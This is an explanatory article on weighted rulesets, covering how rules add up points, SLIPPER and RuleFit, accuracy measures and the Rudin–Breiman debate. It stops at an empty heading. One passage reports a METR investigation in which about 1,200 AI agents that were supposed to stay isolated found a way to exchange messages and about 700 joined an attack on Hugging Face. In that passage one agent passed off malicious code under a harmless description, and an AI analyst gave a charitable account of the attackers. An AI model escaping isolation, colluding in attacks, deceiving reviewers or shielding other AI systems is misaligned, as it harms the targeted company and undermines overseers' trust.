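# Weighted rulesets as an interpretable alternative to neural predictors

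## What a weighted ruleset is and what it is compared with

A weighted ruleset is a machine learning model made up of if-then rules, each with a number of points attached, plus a constant. To predict whether an email is spam, for example, or whether a patient has diabetes, the model adds the constant to the points of every rule that applies. The total gives the prediction. When the ruleset is small, a person can do this arithmetic by hand, which is impractical with a neural network. Much of the interest in such models comes from fields like health care and criminal justice, where someone may have to justify a decision.

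### Rules, conditions and coverage

The "if" part of a rule is one or more conditions joined by "and". Each condition is a test that a case passes or fails, such as "age is over 60" or "season is winter". A rule covers a case that passes all of its conditions. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) includes a function that determines whether a rule covers a case in its definition of the learning task. A rule's coverage is the set of cases it covers, or their share of the total. If 200 of 1,000 patients satisfy a rule's conditions, its coverage is 20%.

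In tables of data, most conditions compare a single column with a value or threshold, but other tests are possible. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, learn rules that use regular expressions (search patterns for text), including one that finds a high creatinine value in a patient's notes. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, let a condition compare a weighted sum of several columns with a threshold. This shortens the ruleset, though they concede that it makes the mental arithmetic harder.

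A useful model needs several rules, and rules overlap. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) illustrates the problem with flight delays. One rule gives a 0.72 chance of delay in winter snow, and another gives a 0.35 chance for an evening departure from a large hub. A flight that leaves a large hub in snowfall at 18:30 on December 20 satisfies both rules.

A rule list uses only the first rule that applies. With the snow rule first, the prediction is 0.72. The evening rule then covers only evening flights that do not leave in winter snow, even though that condition is not printed in the rule. To understand a rule in a long list, the reader has to remember that none of the earlier rules applied.

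The rules in an unordered ruleset have no set sequence, so there must be another way to handle cases that several rules cover. Some methods learn rules for only one class and label a case positive if any rule covers it and negative otherwise, so the rules cannot conflict. Others rank the overlapping rules, for instance by accuracy, and use the best one. Yang and van Leeuwen object that this ranking reintroduces an order that the reader cannot see. When two rules cover the same flight, their own method estimates the chance of delay from all flights that satisfy either rule.

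A weighted ruleset adds up the points of the rules that apply. Each rule's conditions and points stay as written whatever other rules apply, so the order of the rules does not matter. However, a prediction may rest on several rules at once. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) notes that a weighted combination of many rules can be less transparent than a plain rule list.

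### Adding up the points

The formula is:

score(x) = b + Σ w_r · T_r(x)

Here x is the case, b is the constant and w_r is the number of points for rule r. T_r(x) is 1 if rule r applies to x and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all the rules. Behzadimanesh and colleagues treat b as the points of a "default rule" that every case satisfies. For a yes-or-no question, a score above zero means yes. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability, so a score of zero gives 50%.

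Suppose a clinic wants to know which patients will miss their appointments. A learning algorithm has fitted these rules and points to past bookings.

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2 |
| Patient missed at least one of the last three appointments AND booked more than 30 days ahead | +3 |
| Appointment starts before 9:00 | +1.5 |
| Patient confirmed by phone the day before | −2 |

One patient missed an appointment in spring, booked a new one 45 days ahead for 8:30, and confirmed it by phone yesterday. All three rules apply, and the score is −2 + 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. The model predicts a missed appointment, with a probability of 62%.

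The reader can also see which facts the prediction depends on. If the appointment were at 11:00 instead of 8:30, the score would be −1, and the model would predict that the patient will come. Without the phone call, the score would be 2.5, which means a 92% probability that the patient will miss the appointment. In a rule list with the missed-appointment rule on top, the phone call would have made no difference.

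Not every weighted ruleset allows negative points. *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* (Cohen and Singer, 1999) introduced SLIPPER, a rule learner in which only the constant favours the negative class, so the phone rule could not appear in a SLIPPER ruleset. Behzadimanesh and colleagues allow negative points, and in a ruleset they print for telling one species of iris from the others, three of the four rules have them.

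Some methods also let T_r(x) take any value between 0 and 1. An appointment at 9:05 might count as "early" to a degree of 0.6 and add 0.9 points instead of 1.5. In *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), a rule for predicting events combines its conditions in this soft way: every condition that holds less than fully pulls a sum below zero, and an S-shaped function converts the sum into a degree. FLARE, the rule learner in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), also adds up fuzzy rules. Methods use soft tests mostly for a technical reason, which is that they provide a gradient, the signal by which neural networks learn, while hard yes-or-no tests don't. Soft tests make the rules somewhat harder to read, because the reader has to multiply as well as add.

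### Where rule learning comes from

In a lecture, Fürnkranz traces rule learning back to Michalski's AQ in the 1960s, followed by PRISM and CN2 in the 1980s and FOIL in the 1990s. Programs in this family use sequential covering. They learn one rule, remove the examples it covers, and repeat with the remaining examples until the rules suffice. Because each rule is learned from examples the earlier rules didn't cover, this method naturally produces a rule list.

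Decision trees developed alongside rule learners. A tree splits the data by one question after another, so every path from root to leaf amounts to a rule. No two paths cover the same case, but Yang and van Leeuwen point out that some of the conditions serve only to keep the tree well-formed. Cohen's *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995) presented the rule learner RIPPER, which matched or beat C4.5rules, a program that turns trees into rules, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems.

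SLIPPER used a sum of rules instead of a list, and boosting instead of sequential covering. Boosting keeps all the examples and gives more weight to those that earlier rules got wrong. In 2026, Kumar and colleagues kept this procedure but had a language model write each rule.

### Black boxes, embeddings and sparse autoencoders

A black box is a predictor whose calculation a person cannot follow, either because the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret (Rudin 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). When the problem is complexity, the model's size matters more than its form. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard strong predictor for tables of data, are a large sum of decision trees and fit the additive formula above exactly. But 500 trees with eight leaves each make 4,000 rules, and each case matches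 500 of them, one per tree. Behzadimanesh and colleagues likewise say that people consider such ensembles uninterpretable because of their scale.

Neural networks are also opaque because of how they represent their input. A network converts its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input inside the network. In Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, this list has 2,304 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The individual numbers seldom have a meaning that a person could name, since one number may respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network fits more concepts into an embedding than the embedding has numbers by giving each concept a direction that involves many of the numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks,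 stresses that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Whether or not it is correct, a condition such as "number 1,407 exceeds 0.3" is poorly suited to a rule that people are supposed to read.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to provide better rule conditions. Its encoder turns an embedding into a much longer list of feature activations, almost all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the embedding by multiplying each active feature by a learned direction and adding up the results. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt embedding and the amount of activation, so only a few features are active at a time. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) had 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at once, depending on the setting. Researchers hope that each feature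 has one meaning, and they look for it in the inputs that activate the feature most.

A rule built on SAE features can predict well, but it is much less safe to assume that those features are the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial embeddings out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reproduced the embeddings fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. On real language models, SAEs with parts held at or near random values scored almost as high for interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90). According to the survey, when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

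### Measures of accuracy

The error rate is the share of predictions that are wrong. It is easy to understand, but when one outcome is rare, a predictor can achieve a low error rate by always predicting the common one. Suppose patients miss 100 of the clinic's 1,000 appointments. A ruleset that catches 60 of these and raises 60 false alarms makes 100 errors, an error rate of 10%. Predicting that every patient will come gives the same error rate but catches no missed appointments.

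| Predictor | Error rate | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruleset | 10% | 76.7% | 0.74 |
| "Everyone comes" | 10% | 50% | 0.47 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives the model catches (60 of 100) and the share of negatives it rejects (840 of 900). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall, the share of the class's true members that the model finds. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays low if either value is low.

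*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro-F1, unlike balanced accuracy, depends on how common each class is. If patients missed only 10 appointments in 1,000, and the ruleset still caught the same share of missed appointments and rejected the same share of kept ones, its balanced accuracy would stay at 76.7% but its macro-F1 would drop to about 0.55. A macro-F1 from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to another. Opitz also warns that a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, is also called macro-F1, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

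AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores rank cases, rather than whether its yes-or-no predictions are correct. *LxCIM* (2025) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The constant b in a weighted ruleset therefore has no effect on AUROC. Adding 10 to b would make the clinic's model predict that every patient stays away, but it would not change the ranking of patients.

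Papers disagree on whether AUROC is misleading when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive because many false alarms can still be a small fraction of a very large number of negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects this criticism, arguing that AUROC measures ranking and is not meant to reflect the consequences of errors. The second paper seems right about what AUROC measures, but a clinic still has to count its false alarms separately.

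### Predicting, imitating and stating causes

People use printed rules to make three different claims, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

Rules are most closely linked to predictions when the rules themselves are the predictor. If the clinic runs the ruleset above, a reader who traces the sum is following the calculation that produced the prediction. The ruleset therefore describes that calculation correctly, even when the prediction is wrong. Rudin's main argument for interpretable models is that they provide their own explanations, which are "faithful to what the model actually computes".

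If the clinic instead runs a neural network and an analyst fits rules to its outputs, the rules are a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a black box. In *RCProb*, Obregon (2026) uses a small ruleset in this way to approximate a large tree ensemble. Researchers test a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. High fidelity does not guarantee that the rules are faithful, meaning that they describe the calculation the original performs. In Rudin's example, a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, which the black box never uses.

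A causal claim is about the world, not about a model. In the clinic's data, patients who confirm by phone miss fewer appointments, and the rule deducts two points for confirming. The call may remind them, or reliable people may be more likely to pick up the phone, in which case calling more patients would not reduce missed appointments. The ruleset predicts equally well either way, so its accuracy cannot show which explanation is right, but an experiment could.

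One model can be read in all three ways. In *XNNTab*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) train a neural network on tabular data, pass its embedding through an SAE, and predict with a weighted sum of the SAE's features. Afterwards, a separate rule learner describes each feature in terms of the original columns. On census data, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, one feature is strongly active for 15,294 people. Its rule (not married, below a certain level of education, no very large capital gain) covers 11,625 of them, or 76%. For the rest, the feature still counts in the sum, although its rule does not apply. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but they acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and sometimes missing. Even a rule that matched its feature perfectly would not show that getting married raises a person's income.

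## Three views on whether rules should replace neural predictors

Researchers disagree about whether weighted rulesets, or any other readable models, should replace neural networks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should be based on models that people can read. *Statistical Modeling*, by the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), puts accuracy on new data first, and several writers on medical AI take a similar view. A newer approach uses neural networks to find patterns, then states those patterns as rules. Much of the dispute is factual and concerns whether readable models predict less accurately.

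### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin objects to surrogates because they must be wrong on some inputs. If an explanation matched a black box completely, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. If a surrogate ruleset agrees with the clinic's neural network on 90% of patients, then for the other 10% it gives reasons for a prediction the network never made. In Rudin's view, people who cannot rely on the explanation cannot rely on the black box either.

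The clinic could catch these disagreements by running both models on every patient, but even a high rate of agreement wouldn't make the surrogate faithful to the network. A short ruleset might in principle match a network on every possible patient, but then the clinic could use the ruleset instead of the network, as Rudin recommends.

Some researchers accept that explanations are imperfect but still find them useful. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o made predictions on artificial data with the help of explanations of varying quality. On one measure, its error was 3.36 with 10% noise in the explanations and 0.98 with 1%. So explanations that are nearly right can help a predictor. But better predictions don't address Rudin's concern that a judge may believe a false account of why a black box rated a defendant as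 dangerous.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. It takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (assuming the errors are independent). COMPAS also appears to ignore the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider it separately, but she suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out.

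Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS. This comparison is a strong argument against paying for a secret formula, but a weaker one against neural networks, because COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published it.

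The models she recommends include scoring systems, which are weighted rulesets with whole-number points. One of them uses five conditions to predict whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. Four conditions add one point each, and being at least 40 years old at release subtracts one. Applying the logistic function to the total minus 1 gives the predicted risk, which is 11.9% for a total of −1 and 95.3% for a total of 4.

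In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) traces her position to a project that began in 2007, when her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included dispatchers' notes and cable records from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the columns. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy. That is a good reason to use readable models during development, but it doesn't settle which model to deploy, because a black box trained on the corrected data might have improved too.

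Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

A ban of this kind would change little if accurate interpretable models were rare. Rudin expects them to be common, and her argument starts from the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for how many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman's example is choosing five of 30 variables for a linear model. There are about 140,000 ways to choose, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error, although each implies that different variables matter.

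The Rashomon set collects all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the set of models under consideration, for instance all weighted rulesets with at most ten rules. L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of F. Suppose the clinic considers 10,000 rulesets. The best has an error rate of 10%, and 300 of them, including the best, have an error rate of at most 11%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the Rashomon set has 300 members and the ratio is 3%.

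Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably includes a readable model. Size alone doesn't guarantee this, because all the good models could be complicated. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, proves that a simple and nearly optimal model exists under certain assumptions. Roughly, every complex model must have a simple model within some distance δ of it, and the Rashomon set must contain the whole region within δ of some complex model. That model's simple neighbour is then in the set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model. If the set contains four such regions that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

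"Simple" here means belonging to a smaller class of functions. Rudin's example is polynomials, where a lower degree counts as simpler. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will be short or that its conditions will make sense to a doctor. It also gives no method for finding the model, and Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally hard.

### Noisy outcomes

Rudin and her collaborators expect large Rashomon sets where outcomes are noisy, meaning that two identical cases can turn out differently. Whether someone is arrested within two years of leaving prison, for example, may depend on whether they happen to find a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova and colleagues, sets out the argument in four steps:

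1. Noise increases the variance of a model's error.
2. Flexible models therefore overfit: they pick up accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this in testing and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, good models make up a larger share of the total, because bad models multiply exponentially faster than good ones as a class becomes more complex.

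*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin et al., 2024) then applies the argument about neighbouring models again and concludes that an even simpler class is likely to do about as well.

These results hold only if the outcome is noisy enough and simple models can approximate complex ones well enough. The third step also relies on an analyst who tests the model and responds sensibly. Someone who wants to know whether ten rules can match a neural network on a particular dataset still has to try it.

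Rudin concedes that complex neural networks dominate vision and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, because if a photo shows a chair, the right answer is always "chair". But simple models can also be competitive when the outcome isn't noisy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any kind of model does well.

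Many tasks fall between these cases. If the clinic wanted to predict missed appointments from doctors' notes, the outcome would be noisy but the input would be text. Rules could fail on this task because nobody has good conditions to put in them. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful columns, so it leaves this case open.

Rudin made a broader claim in her most recent statement, an August interview with the website AIhub (Scallan, 2026, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*). She said that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support a black box's complexity, and that her group had shown "under very general conditions" that simple models do as well as complex ones when there is noise. Her 2025 summary was more careful about the conditions. In the interview, she added that a large Rashomon set lets people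 pick a model that also meets other requirements, such as fairness. The same variety is a problem for anyone who wants to infer causes from a ruleset, since equally accurate rulesets can name different conditions.

A high-stakes task with noisy outcomes and meaningful columns would count against Rudin's view if a black box clearly beat every readable model on it, even after experts had cleaned up the data and properly optimized the readable models. In 2018 Rudin wrote that such a task might exist but she had not come across one. For a fair test, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as readable. Rudin wants a broad definition that varies by field, but without a fixed limit on, say, the number of rules, her supporters could answer any defeat by allowing a slightly larger model.

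### Tested performance first

Breiman drew a different lesson from the Rashomon effect. His essay, subtitled "The Two Cultures", criticizes statisticians who assume that a certain kind of formula generated their data and then draw conclusions about nature from the fitted formula. He estimated that 98% of statisticians worked this way. If several formulas fit equally well but imply different explanations, no single explanation deserves much trust. Breiman wanted to judge models by their predictions on new cases instead, and advised statisticians "to go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

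He believed that accuracy usually requires giving up simplicity, and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, in which perhaps 100 trees vote, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In his tests, replacing one tree with a forest cut the error rate for recognizing letters from 12.4% to 3.4%, but for predicting diabetes only from 25.3% to 24.2%. That fits Rudin's theory, since diabetes is presumably much noisier than letter recognition. But the pattern isn't consistent. On a small dataset of glass types, a single tree had a high error rate of 30.4%, and the forest still cut it to 22.0%.

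Rudin replies that Breiman compared forests with the wrong simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that relies on rules of thumb and never optimizes the tree as a whole. Modern programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, had objected in a published comment on Breiman's essay, reporting that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman considered this result an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

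In medicine, the argument for performance also draws on how doctors already work. The philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and the reason it works remains uncertain. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that careful testing protects patients better than a convincing account of how something works, and that choosing a less accurate model without a compensating benefit puts patients at risk.

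One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a drug trial measures what happens when doctors give patients the drug, whereas an accuracy test measures only how well a model predicts. London discusses a case where this difference matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals typically sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. A trial of the hospital's decisions might also have exposed the problem, but only by harming patients.

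Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors sound reassurance about individual patients. They recommended testing models thoroughly instead, both on their original population and elsewhere. Rudin also considers such explanations weak, but she would replace the black box rather than rely on testing it. In one of her examples, maps of the image regions a classifier used were almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Boris Babic and colleagues are also sceptical of explanations. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes them as noting that the black box still makes the decisions, typically because it is the most accurate option.

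Others defend explanations or interpretability in medicine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' understanding of a black box and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reject the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice". In a 2025 review, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction seems sensible because a doctor who makes the final decision can weigh the model's output against other evidence.

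The case for putting performance first would weaken if black boxes passed thorough tests and then failed because of flaws that someone reading the model would have spotted. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which describes the X-ray machine and not the patient's illness. Tests at hospitals with different equipment could also have revealed this flaw. Readability therefore matters most where such tests are slow, expensive or impossible.

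### Networks that find patterns and rules that state them

CLIPPER, a system by Kumar and colleagues, uses a neural network only during training. A language model writes each rule using a sample of labelled cases, and an ordinary program calculates the rule's points from the full training data. Predicting a new case then requires only running the rules. Kumar and colleagues argue that language models have background knowledge that older rule learners lack. Language models can also write kinds of conditions, such as text patterns, that are hard to find by systematic search.

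Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to XNNTab, whose rules only describe a network's features, but not to CLIPPER, whose rules are the predictor. Rudin does accept black boxes, including networks, during development as a way to find out what accuracy is achievable. She suggests that if a black box has found an important pattern, an interpretable model might find it too.

A network may owe its accuracy to thousands of faint cues that no short ruleset can capture, and a ruleset that listed them all would be too long to interpret. If rules written with a network's help regularly lost most of the network's accuracy advantage, there would be little reason to prefer them to rules learned directly from data. It would also be a problem if readers approved rules based on a language model's errors. CLIPPER scores every rule on the training data, which should remove many of these rules, but not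 the ones that the data happen to support.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used simple rules to analyze an attack by AI agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside researchers used regular expressions to sort 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board by type. For example, they counted an entry that began with "zzHOLD" as coordination and one that began with "zzASK" as a question or request. About 87% of the entries were pieces of files. The researchers left 7% unsorted because they didn't want to add less reliable patterns.

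Kumar and colleagues cite this as a case where having AI agents classify the messages directly would have been undesirable because they are biased. METR did worry that the AI agents helping with the analysis gave an "overly charitable picture" of the agents under investigation. One of the attackers had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. But METR doesn't give this bias as its reason for using text patterns, and it used AI classifiers for other tasks, such as identifying which project a message belonged to. The first word of a message is often enough to identify it as a question, but it is not a reliable way to tell what the sender was working on.

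The patterns were also harder to check than their simplicity suggests. AI agents worked out the details of most of them. The investigators didn't have time to inspect each pattern closely, so they looked at samples of the sorted messages, and METR was "not fully confident" that the patterns matched the intended design.

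## How rules and their weights are learned from tables of data

To learn a weighted ruleset from a table, an algorithm has to choose the rules and decide how many points each one gets. Choosing the rules is harder because there are so many possible ones. A table that allows 100 conditions allows 161,700 rules with exactly three conditions. Once the rules are chosen, setting their points is close to ordinary regression. Learning methods differ mainly in how they avoid searching through every possible rule.

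### How SLIPPER sets the points

SLIPPER adds one rule per round. Each training example has a weight, which starts at 1/n if there are n examples and changes from round to round. The weights always sum to 1. For a given rule, p is the total weight of the positive examples it covers, and q is the total weight of the negative examples it covers. The rule gets this many points:

α = ½ ln(p / q)

A rule that covers equal weights of positives and negatives gets no points, and a rule that covers no negatives would get infinitely many. To keep the score finite, Cohen and Singer add 1/(2n) to both p and q. With 1,000 examples, no rule can then get more than about 3.8 points.

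SLIPPER then reweights the examples. It multiplies the weight of each covered positive by e^(−α) and the weight of each covered negative by e^α. It leaves the weights of uncovered examples unchanged, then divides all the weights by their new total, Z, so that they sum to 1 again. As a result, positives that the rule classifies correctly count for less, and negatives that it classifies incorrectly count for more.

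Ignoring the small smoothing term, a rule with p = 0.30 and q = 0.05 gets ½ ln 6, or about 0.90 points. The weight of the covered positives falls from 0.30 to 0.1225, and the weight of the covered negatives rises from 0.05 to 0.1225. The uncovered examples still have a weight of 0.65, so the total, Z, is 0.895. Dividing by Z gives each covered group a weight of 0.137 and the uncovered examples a weight of 0.726. Under the new weights, this rule is no better than chance, so the next round has to look for a different pattern.

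### Why the search maximizes √p − √q

The formula for the points comes from making Z as small as possible. Before the division, the total weight is:

Z = (1 − p − q) + p·e^(−α) + q·e^α

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives p·e^(−α) = q·e^α. Solving for α gives ½ ln(p/q). The equation also explains why the covered positives and negatives ended up with equal weights in the example. Both sides equal √(pq), so:

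Z = 1 − p − q + 2√(pq) = 1 − (√p − √q)²

In the example, √0.30 − √0.05 is 0.324, and 1 − 0.324² is 0.895, as before.

A small Z is desirable because the product of the Z values from all rounds limits the error rate on the training data. This product equals the average of e^(−y·score) over the training examples, where y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The exponential is at least 1 when the score is on the wrong side of zero, and it is never negative, so the error rate can't be higher than the product. If Z were 0.895 in every round, the training error would be at most 33% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty.

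SLIPPER only accepts rules that favour the positive class, so p must be larger than q, and the smallest Z belongs to the rule with the largest √p − √q. This measure balances coverage against accuracy:

| Rule | p | q | Share of covered weight that is positive | √p − √q | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 0.224 | 0.950 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 0.324 | 0.895 |
| Broad | 0.45 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.224 | 0.950 |

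The narrow rule, which makes no mistakes but covers little, has the same score as the broad rule, which covers a lot but is often wrong. The medium rule scores higher than both. If the search had maximized p − q instead, the medium and broad rules would have tied at 0.25.

### The search and the default rule

SLIPPER builds each rule one condition at a time instead of trying every possible rule. Each round, it randomly splits the data, using about two thirds of the total weight to grow a rule and the rest to prune it. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and keeps adding the condition that increases √p − √q the most. A condition can require a column to have a certain value, or a number to be at most or at least some threshold that occurs in the data. The rule stops growing when it no longer covers any negative examples or when no further condition increases this difference.

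Rules grown in this way often fit accidents of the data, so SLIPPER next tries deleting the last condition, the last two, and so on. It tests each shortened rule on the pruning data, but with the points calculated from the growing data. This penalizes rules whose points are too high. If a rule got 3 points because it covered almost no negatives in the growing data, each negative that it covers in the pruning data counts for about 20 times (e³) its own weight. After choosing a rule, SLIPPER calculates its final points from all the data.

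In each round, the learner compares the default rule, which supplies the constant, with the best new rule and picks the one with the smaller Z. Suppose that positives had 40% of the weight at the start of the example above. The default rule's Z would then be 0.980, so the learner would pick the medium rule, whose Z is 0.895. After the reweighting, positives have only 25% of the weight, because the medium rule covers many of them. The default rule's Z is now 0.864, so the learner picks it in the second round and gives it −0.55 points, unless the search finds a rule with √p − √q above 0.368. With these two rules, a case that the medium rule covers scores 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and counts as positive, while any other case scores −0.55.

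Kumar and colleagues, who rewrote SLIPPER before developing CLIPPER, describe this step a little differently. They say the default rule is used when the search finds only a rule with q larger than p.

SLIPPER can choose the same rule in several rounds, and it often does this with the default rule. At the end, it merges identical rules and adds up their points, which shortens the ruleset without changing any prediction. It picks the number of rounds, up to 100, by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. On 32 benchmark problems, SLIPPER had a lower error rate than RIPPER on 20 and a higher one on nine, but it needed more rules, averaging 17.8 to RIPPER's 6.0. Kumar and colleagues' version of SLIPPER produced smaller rulesets, averaging 8.9 rules, and was the strongest of the 12 interpretable learners they compared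 on eight datasets.

SLIPPER's main weakness is that it can't revise its earlier decisions. If a later rule makes part of an earlier one redundant, the earlier rule keeps its points. SLIPPER can add points by choosing the rule again, but it can't remove them, because that would require a copy of the rule with negative points.

### RuleFit: rules from trees, points from regression

RuleFit avoids this problem by collecting the rules first and then setting all their points together. In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) grow several hundred small decision trees and turn every node except the root into a rule. The rule's conditions are the ones on the path from the root to that node. Suppose a tree first splits people by whether they are under 34, and then splits the younger group by whether they rent their home. This tree yields four rules: under 34, 34 or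 over, under 34 and renting, and under 34 and not renting. A tree with t leaves yields 2(t − 1) rules, so the 333 trees in their examples, which average four leaves, produce about 2,000.

A regression then chooses the points by minimizing:

prediction error + λ · Σ |w_r|

The second part, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of all the points, multiplied by a number λ. Each point a rule gets, positive or negative, therefore adds λ to the penalty. If a rule's first small fraction of a point would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty, the rule gets exactly zero points and drops out. A penalty on the squares of the points would leave most rules in the model, because very small numbers of points would add almost nothing to it. Friedman and Popescu choose λ by testing on data that the regression has not used, and the penalty usually eliminates 80–90% of the terms.

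Rules are bad at describing steady trends. If each extra year of age raises the risk by the same amount, a ruleset needs many thresholds to approximate a straight line. In RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu therefore also include the original columns in the regression as linear terms, with extreme values cut off, and use the penalty to select which ones to keep.

Even after the penalty removes most of the rules, the model may still be hard to read. Friedman and Popescu used RuleFit to predict the median house value in 506 neighbourhoods around Boston from 13 columns, and the final model had 215 terms. They ranked the terms by importance, which for a rule is the size of its points multiplied by √(s(1 − s)), where s is its coverage. Rules that cover almost all or almost none of the neighbourhoods therefore rank low unless their points are large. The highest-ranked rule adds $10,100 and covers only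 five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill.

Two other rules near the top of the ranking are almost identical. One adds $2,260 if houses have more than 6.62 rooms on average and the concentration of nitric oxide, a pollutant, is below 0.67. The other adds $1,300 and differs only in requiring more than 6.64 rooms. Nearly every neighbourhood that satisfies one satisfies both, so a reader can't learn what larger houses are worth from either number alone. Five of the nine most important terms involve the number of rooms. In a neighbourhood with low pollution, few pupils per teacher, fairly high taxes and some distance from the main employment centres, an increase from 6.5 to 7.5 rooms changes the result of all five rules and raises the predicted value by $10,560. To work this out, a reader has to find all the relevant rules, and the other 206 terms may include more of them.

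### Generalized linear rule models

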